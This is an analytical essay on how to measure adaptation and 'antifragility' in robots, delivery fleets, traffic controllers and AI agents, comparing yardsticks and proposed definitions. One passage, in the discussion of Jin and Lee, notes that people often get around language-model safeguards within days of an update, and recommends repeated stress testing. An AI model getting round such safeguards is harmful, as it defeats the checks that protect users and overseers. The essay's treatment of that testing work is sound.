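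An agent with a fixed goal can still improve. In the lava experiment, the goal stayed the same, and agents that found the shortcut reached the goal sooner. Fixed goals also prevent a kind of cheating, because an agent that could choose its own goal might pick one it had already achieved. But a robot whose fixed goal is to make a delivery cannot give it up to help an injured person, even when it should.

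A more direct cause is that some scoring scales have a maximum. In NovelGym, a grid world in which agents make a pogo stick, Goel and colleagues trained every agent until it succeeded in all its attempts, so its success rate could not rise any further. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes SAIL-ON's military test, in which an agent gets 1 point for destroying the target without friendly casualties and half a point for failing to destroy it but losing nobody. The score depends on the outcome of the mission rather than the agent's past performance, but an agent that completes the mission in half the time still gets 1 point.

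To detect improvements above this ceiling, Goel and colleagues also measured the change in the time an agent needs to finish the task. They tried this measure with the chest that holds everything needed for the pogo stick. The original plan had 13 steps, but the chest seems to allow a route of about four: approach the chest, take its contents, approach the crafting table and make the pogo stick. Neural networks that kept learning after the chest appeared saved only about three steps. (The measure's formula and the published results appear to use opposite signs, but the discussion makes clear that the networks became faster.) Their success rates, 98% and 100%, did not show that they could have done much better.

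### Tests full of harmful changes

Eight of NovelGym's 12 changes make the task harder, three are irrelevant to it and only one helps. Other tests exclude helpful changes by design. Singh and colleagues reject any change that leaves the old solution working, which rules out a new tool that only offers a faster method. Gamage and colleagues also ruled out such changes in Angry Birds. They score agents by their success rate on the final tasks and by the area under the success curve. Neither measure uses an earlier baseline, but with changes like these, an agent can often do no better than regain its old level.

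Experimenters have a good reason to choose changes that an agent can't ignore but can overcome. If an agent can ignore a change and still succeed, they learn little about its ability to adapt. They learn just as little from a change that makes the task impossible, since every agent fails.

Aiming to return to baseline may also be realistic. Engineers have usually tuned a working system to its surroundings, so a random change is more likely to hurt it than to help. It is hard to establish how much more likely, because missed opportunities, unlike failures, rarely leave records. For example, an operator receives a call when a delivery robot gets stuck behind a fence, but nobody may ever find out that the robot is still walking around a fence that someone has removed.

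NovGrid shows that researchers can include helpful changes without much difficulty. Balloch and colleagues sort changes by whether they make the best solution longer, shorter or different but equally long, and they give four examples of each. Researchers could have used such a mix from the start, so their heavy use of harmful changes reflects what they wanted to test, not a technical necessity.

### Behaviour that certifiers have already examined

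Regulators usually approve a machine based on tests. If the machine later behaves differently, those tests may no longer apply, even if the new behaviour is better. The managers of Deep Space 1 rejected the repair to Remote Agent's code for a similar reason. A controller that returns a damaged aircraft to its normal response is easier to approve than one that produces a new, better response, because pilots and inspectors already know how the aircraft normally responds.

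This is a strong reason for caution in aircraft and medicine, but it supports limiting bad behaviour more than limiting good performance. Sha's Simplex architecture lets the main controller outperform every earlier version as long as the backup can still keep the machine safe. Regulators can also approve some improvements in advance. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for later changes together with a medical device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. But the plan has to describe the changes, so it does not cover an improvement that nobody foresaw.

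Certification can't explain why researchers aimed for the baseline in Monopoly or grid worlds, where no regulator has to approve anything. Better explanations there are that past performance is easy to measure and that researchers chose to study harmful changes. For aircraft controllers, the tradition of tracking a reference and certification requirements probably matter more.

### Four yardsticks for one fleet

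The two parcel fleets can be compared with their own past, with a copy that did not adapt, with an oracle that uses the best possible routes, or with people. Suppose a copy that kept to its old routes would deliver 30 parcels an hour after the bridge closed and 100 after the road opened. Suppose also that human dispatchers would manage 60 and 110. The fleets' scores as a share of each yardstick are then:

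| Yardstick | Bridge closes, fleet delivers 65 | New road opens, fleet delivers 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 65% | 100% |
| Unadapted self | 217% | 100% |
| Oracle | 93% | 71% |
| Human | 108% | 91% |

Comparing the fleet with its *past self* shows customers whether the service is as good as it was. A hospital that needs 100 deliveries an hour has a problem if it gets 65, however well the fleet has adapted. But this comparison doesn't separate the fleet's skill from the difficulty of the new conditions.

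Comparing each fleet with an *unadapted copy* under the same conditions distinguishes the two. The first fleet more than doubled its deliveries by adapting, while the second gained nothing. The comparison does not show whether there was anything to gain, because the second fleet would get the same 100% if the new road led nowhere useful.

Comparing a system with an *oracle* shows how much better it could have done, but an oracle is the hardest yardstick to obtain outside a simulation. Used alone, it can also make a system appear to have adapted when it hasn't. If a change barely affects the best routes, a fleet that ignores it may still score 95%.

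Human performance is a practical substitute for the best possible score because it shows that a certain level can be reached. But the human score depends on who is tested and what they already know. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes only from testers who finished each level. Once machines pass the human score, it also no longer shows how much they could still improve. The first fleet, for example, beats its dispatchers but still falls five parcels short of the best possible result.

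The most informative score uses both the unadapted copy and the oracle, as Li, Ai and colleagues did for walking robots. It measures how much of the possible gain over the unadapted copy the system achieves. After the bridge closed, adapting could add at most 40 parcels an hour to the unadapted copy's 30. The fleet added 35, or 88% of the possible gain, even though it fell to 65% of its baseline. After the road opened, adapting could again add 40, but the fleet stayed at 100% of its baseline and added nothing.

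## Proposals to gain from disruption

Mujumdar and colleagues borrow the idea of antifragility from Taleb. Taleb's mathematical version, however, is about how a system responds to variation, so a system can be antifragile without learning anything.

### When variation helps on average

A doctor can give a patient two equal doses of a drug, or a larger dose followed by a smaller one. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, ask when the uneven treatment works better. If f(x) is the benefit of a dose x, and λ is the size of the variation, the gain from unevenness is

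gain = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

The gain is positive if f is *convex* (its graph curves upwards) and negative if f is *concave* (its graph curves downwards). Studies that Taleb and West cite suggest a convex response in patients on breathing machines. Constant high pressure harms them, but occasional spikes can reopen collapsed parts of the lung.

Suppose a delivery robot has a regular route that always takes 10 minutes and a second route through a market, and can check how crowded the market is before it leaves. If the market route also takes 10 minutes every day, it saves no time. If it takes 5 minutes on half the days and 15 on the others, the robot uses it only on the faster days, and its average trip falls to 7.5 minutes. The market route still takes 10 minutes on average, so the whole saving comes from the variation.

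Remote operators respond in the opposite way. Suppose they can answer 40 requests a minute, and a request expires if nobody answers it within the minute. If 40 arrive every minute, the operators answer them all. If arrivals alternate between 20 and 60 a minute, they answer 20 and then 40, an average of 30.

A convex response can also end in disaster outside its normal range, for instance if a dense crowd tramples the robot. Taleb and West therefore define antifragility only for a particular range of variation in one quantity, and require limited losses as well as a convex response.

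### A robot on an oil spill

Mujumdar and colleagues define antifragility for machines that plan. Such a machine has to get from its current state to a goal. A *hazard* is a pair of states, s and t: when the machine reaches s, its surroundings may throw it into t. There are three kinds of plan:

- A *fragile* plan passes through a hazard state s from which the machine may land in a state t with no way to reach the goal.
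- A *robust* plan avoids every hazard state.
- A *resilient* plan may pass through hazard states, but from every resulting state t another plan leads to the goal.

A whole system is fragile if, for at least one task, all its plans are fragile. It is robust if it has a robust plan for every task, and resilient if every plan for every task is resilient. It is antifragile if, whenever it is fragile to a set of hazards, it eventually becomes robust or resilient to them.

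Their example is a wheeled robot on a floor divided into a 5 × 6 grid:

1. The robot plans a route using two actions, MOVE and TURN. Its software also contains smaller versions of both, but hides them from the planner because they need more precise position sensing.
2. The robot runs into oil that was not in its plan and slides off its route.
3. Software identifies the oil from camera images and looks up the fact that MOVE and TURN do not work on it. It hides those two actions, prepares the extra sensing and unlocks the small ones.
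4. The robot creeps out of the oil. The software then restores MOVE and TURN, so the planner has four actions.
5. On its next task, the robot plans around the oil it knows about. If it hits a new spill, it can use the small actions immediately. It can also plan a route straight through a known spill if that costs less than going around.

The robot is better prepared for oil than it was, but its new actions were in the software from the start. Mujumdar and colleagues expect the objection that hiding them is artificial, and answer that extra actions slow down planning and need extra sensors. More actions do make planning harder, since a ten-step plan has 1,024 possible sequences with two available actions and more than a million with four. But the spill is still a signal to unlock built-in actions, using knowledge about oil that someone had already entered. The example also assumes that small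 moves on oil always work as intended.

A system that was never fragile automatically meets the definition, so a robot that never slips and never improves counts as antifragile. The definition also doesn't include efficiency. A route through the oil may be more efficient than a detour, but nothing shows that it is more efficient than the original route across a clean floor. Mujumdar and colleagues demonstrate a change from fragile to not fragile, and acknowledge that they still have to quantify any improvement in performance.

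They also suggest that a system could treat any excessive cost as a hazard and look for better plans even when nothing unforeseen has happened. This is sensible, but the robot would then not need the oil in order to improve.

### Better at the next shock, or better overall?

Mujumdar and colleagues compare antifragile machines to muscles and immune systems, which improve in different ways. Exercise builds strength that a person can use for many other tasks, whereas fighting off a virus mainly makes an immune system better at fighting that virus. Most later proposals are for systems that improve the way immune systems do.

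In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguished weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argued that a fully developed system should be antifragile rather than merely robust, like the immune system, which adapts quickly to adverse events and gets better at handling them.

Researchers at a seminar in Germany the same year similarly defined antifragility as a system's ability to "self-improve its resilience" while it runs. Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola (2024), in *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, report that one group discussed a robot in a hospital emergency department whose performance is measured by the number of patients it serves per hour. Suppose a disruption pushes the robot below an acceptable rate for 20 minutes, and a similar one later does so for only 10. The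 robot has become more resilient, even if it never serves more patients per hour than before the first disruption. The group that wrote the definition noted that an antifragile system need not be resilient yet, as long as it is improving.

A stricter test combines this with Taleb's idea. Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026), in *Beyond Resilience*, write U(θ, s) for how well a system with settings θ performs under a disturbance s. They require two quantities to be positive:

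gain from variation = average of U(θ, s) − U(θ, average s)

gain from adaptation = U(adapted θ, s) − U(θ, s)

In their invented example, performance is 1 − 0.3s² before the system adapts and 1 + 0.2s² afterwards, where s ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The gain from variation rises from −0.025 to about 0.017. At s = 0.4, adaptation raises performance from 0.952 to 1.032. But when s is zero, performance is 1 before and after adaptation, so a system can pass the test without improving in calm conditions.

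Flowerday and colleagues do not claim that any real system has passed. They found that in recordings from an industrial control test rig, later attacks disturbed the process less than earlier ones. They treat this as a sign that such changes can be measured, not as proof that the system adapted.

### Counting the cost of a changing world

Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, uses a definition from online learning, in which a system makes a decision, finds out what it cost, and decides again. The system's *dynamic regret* is its total extra cost compared with a sequence of better decisions that may change over time:

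R = Σ ℓ_t(a_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t)

At time t, ℓ_t is the cost function, a_t is the system's decision and u_t is the decision it is compared with. V measures how much the world changes. Jin calls a system antifragile if the regret R is a strictly concave function of V, so that each further unit of change adds less regret than the one before. The system has to meet this condition for every sequence of decisions u_t that changes at most once every K steps. The hardest case is K = 1, and Jin says that meeting the condition there implies a capacity for perfect prediction.

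Suppose regret, R, is the square root of the amount of change, V. If V quadruples from 100 to 400, regret doubles from 10 to 20, so the system still does worse in the more changeable world. For the same total change, however, it does better when the change is uneven. A calm period with V = 0 and a turbulent one with V = 400 produce a total regret of 20, while two periods with V = 200 produce about 28.

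Existing proofs suggest that even this is impossible in the worst case, because no method can keep up if the best decision keeps shifting unpredictably. Jin replies that real environments have patterns that the proofs leave out, such as gradual change or hidden conditions that a system can learn to infer. But Jin warns that assuming smooth or predictable change may exclude the rare, high-impact surprises called black swans. This seriously limits the reply, because those surprises are the reason for wanting antifragility.

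Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, apply the idea to AI safety and include the people who test and update a system. Their measure is the gap between the best possible policy and the one that looks best under the developers' current picture of the world. The system is antifragile if the average gap shrinks as people update that picture, and fragile if it grows.

A shrinking gap can be misleading, because Jin and Lee let the benchmark change with the environment. Suppose a fleet delivers 100 parcels an hour when 120 are possible. Then a bridge closes, and the fleet delivers 65 when 70 are possible. The gap falls from 20 to 5, which brings the average gap over the two periods down to 12.5, so the fleet counts as antifragile even though it delivers 35 fewer parcels an hour.

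Jin and Lee also argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems. They rely on a theorem that, in any setting with at least three states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs that make a disastrous policy look best. This proves that such failures are possible but does not prove that they are inevitable. Their practical evidence is stronger. People often find new ways around a language model's safeguards within days of an update, so passing a single test is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold the following month. Jin and Lee therefore recommend repeated stress tests and a shared register of AI failures, like the one for software vulnerabilities. They present this as a position to debate and do not test it experimentally.

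### Many bets instead of one

Lehman and colleagues trace the problem to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that an agent will work in the same world it trained in. It also discounts future rewards. At 1% per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value. Finally, it divides experience into separate episodes, so an agent has no reason to avoid wearing out a motor that it will need in the next episode.

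Researchers have relaxed these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues argue that someone then has to specify how the world may vary. Robust methods need a set of possible disturbances, and *meta-learning*, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, needs a range of tasks. Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "anticipate-and-train".

Evolution follows what they call "diversify-and-filter", which has four parts:

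- Lineages that cannot cope die out, however successful they have been.
- New variants keep appearing, and each is in effect a different bet on the future.
- Every species that changes creates new situations for others.
- Any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

Trilobites thrived for more than 200 million years before they went extinct. Zebra mussels, by contrast, evolved elsewhere but spread rapidly in North America's Great Lakes after arriving in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The mussels are weaker evidence than they seem, because people notice species that thrive in a new place but rarely notice those that die on arrival.

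To apply the strategy to machines, Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies that all handle normal tasks, then discarding those that fail on unusual ones. They do not recommend ordinary evolutionary algorithms, whose populations tend to converge quickly on similar solutions.

Suppose ten delivery robots use ten different navigation policies, and seven drive through a clean glass wall. If the company copies the three successful policies to the whole fleet, the fleet has gained from the shock, but only after seven crashes. A company can accept such losses in a simulator but not on a pavement, and a simulator contains only what a person or program has put into it. A more certain benefit of diversity, which requires no learning, is that one bad assumption is less likely to stop every robot at once. Lehman and colleagues point out that training a single policy ignores this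 risk, since hundreds of self-driving cars with the same policy may all fail in the same rare weather.

Part of their evidence is out of date. They cited the ARC puzzles as a sign that models struggle with skills missing from their training data. But by late 2026 the best models had mastered even the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though those games have fixed rules.

### What experiments have measured

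Many reported gains are measured relative to another controller during the same disruption, not to the system's own earlier performance. Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024), in *Antifragile perimeter control*, simulated a city in which a controller decides every three minutes how much traffic may cross the boundary of the centre. After 50 normal training runs, they made each of the next 25 harder than the last, either by adding cars or by reducing the capacity of the centre's roads. The controller faced each new level of disruption before training on it.

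With Sun and colleagues' controller, vehicles spent 27.6% less time on the roads at the highest demand, and 41.9% less at the lowest capacity, than with an ordinary learning controller. But traffic still got worse as the disruption grew. The researchers measured fragility by the skewness of the total time spent over the 25 runs. A positive value means a few runs were far worse than the rest, and a negative value would indicate antifragility. With extra demand, their controller scored 0.43 and the ordinary one 0.84, so both were fragile. Sun and colleagues claim only relative antifragility and say full antifragility may be unattainable for traffic.

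Skewness can also make a network that has collapsed look less fragile than one that is still collapsing. Once the roads are completely jammed, further disruption adds little, so the score levels off and then falls towards zero.

The improvement seems to come largely from better information. The ordinary controller relied on an estimate of normal demand, which the disruption made wrong. The new controller tracked how quickly traffic was building up. It also earned rewards for keeping a buffer below the point of congestion, but removing those rewards increased total time by only about 3% in the test with reduced capacity.

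*Antifragile* can also describe improvement during an attack. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) describes a drone that switches between several robust policies when someone interferes with its observations. The paper includes a theorem that the drone's expected reward improves over time if the interference changes slowly or in steps. The reward can improve in this way while the drone recovers from a loss, even if the drone never exceeds its performance before the attack.

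Some simulated networks of on-off switches have gained from disturbance itself. *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction* (2018) reports that frequent, moderate disturbances increased the complexity of some networks, including models of biological systems. Complexity here means a balance between regularity and change, which may be useful to a cell, but the networks had no task on which they could improve.

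Current language-model agents mostly perform worse when disrupted. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed agents while they worked on two benchmarks, and every model's performance fell, by an average of 21.8% on one and 26.4% on the other. Two models both scored 64.0 when undisturbed, but one's score fell almost three times as much as the other's. The test measures how well agents cope during a disturbance, so it doesn't show whether they could learn from one.

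The Monopoly agent won more often after some rule changes than it had before, but those changes may have suited its way of playing, so the result is not clear evidence of antifragility either.

### The dangers of seeking out shocks

A system has to survive a shock before it can gain from it. Suppose each shock has a 5% chance of destroying a fleet and makes a surviving fleet 10% more productive. After 20 shocks, a surviving fleet delivers 6.7 times as much as at the start. The average across all fleets, counting destroyed ones as zero, is 2.4 times the original level. But 64% of the fleets have been destroyed, so a policy can raise average output while destroying most of the fleets that follow it.

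Jin and Lee answer that antifragility should build on robustness. Engineers would first limit the possible damage, then let the system learn from small failures it can recover from. This answers the objection for shocks whose size engineers can control, but not for an unforeseen event that exceeds the limit.

Deliberate disruption can also hurt people who never agreed to it. Netflix introduced controlled failures into its own services to expose hidden weaknesses, a practice called *chaos engineering*. A failed test at Netflix might interrupt a film, but one on a delivery robot might injure a pedestrian. Jin and Lee recommend simulation and small trials, with user consent and a fallback for tests that can only be run in live use. Jin adds that ordinary disturbances may already provide enough to learn from. That is the more convincing reply for robots in public places, because these disturbances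 happen anyway and can include events that no tester has imagined.

Certification is a harder problem, because each adaptation adds to the behaviours that inspectors have to check. Burton and colleagues say it is an open question how to keep such a system safe after it changes. They suggest that engineers might instead verify the adaptation process, for example by proving that it always brings resilience to within a set distance of the desired level.

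In industrial plants, people usually make the changes. Flowerday and colleagues write that adaptation there is typically a documented engineering change, which is easier to inspect, but the machine does not improve by itself. Serve responded to the bus shelter crash with this kind of change, giving up some speed for safety.

### Does the idea add anything to continual learning?

A system that keeps learning may improve without being disrupted, so antifragility could just be a new name for *continual learning*. Jin and Lee's definition is open to this objection because it requires a shrinking gap but no shock. They reply that ordinary updates react to known problems, while new problems may appear faster than developers can fix them. Lehman and colleagues add that research on continual learning has concentrated on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning a new task erases an old one, rather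 than on new kinds of situation. Both replies identify real shortcomings, but better continual learning could address them.

The idea adds something if the disruption itself improves a system more than undisturbed practice would have. To test this, researchers could give two identical copies of a system equal practice, disrupt only one, and compare them both in ordinary conditions and under a disturbance new to both. Software is easy to copy, but Flowerday and colleagues point out that this test is often infeasible for a physical plant, because only one exists, unless engineers have an accurate simulated copy.

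Singh and colleagues trained a small language model in a way that comes close to meeting the first half of this test. After practicing on the original and altered versions of each task, the model was about three percentage points better at ordinary tasks than after ordinary practice alone. It improved through strain, as a muscle does, but the gain was small and disappeared when the altered tasks were used without their originals. The result shows that practice with disruption can help, but the researchers planned the disruptions as training material, so it doesn't show that the model gained from an event nobody foresaw.
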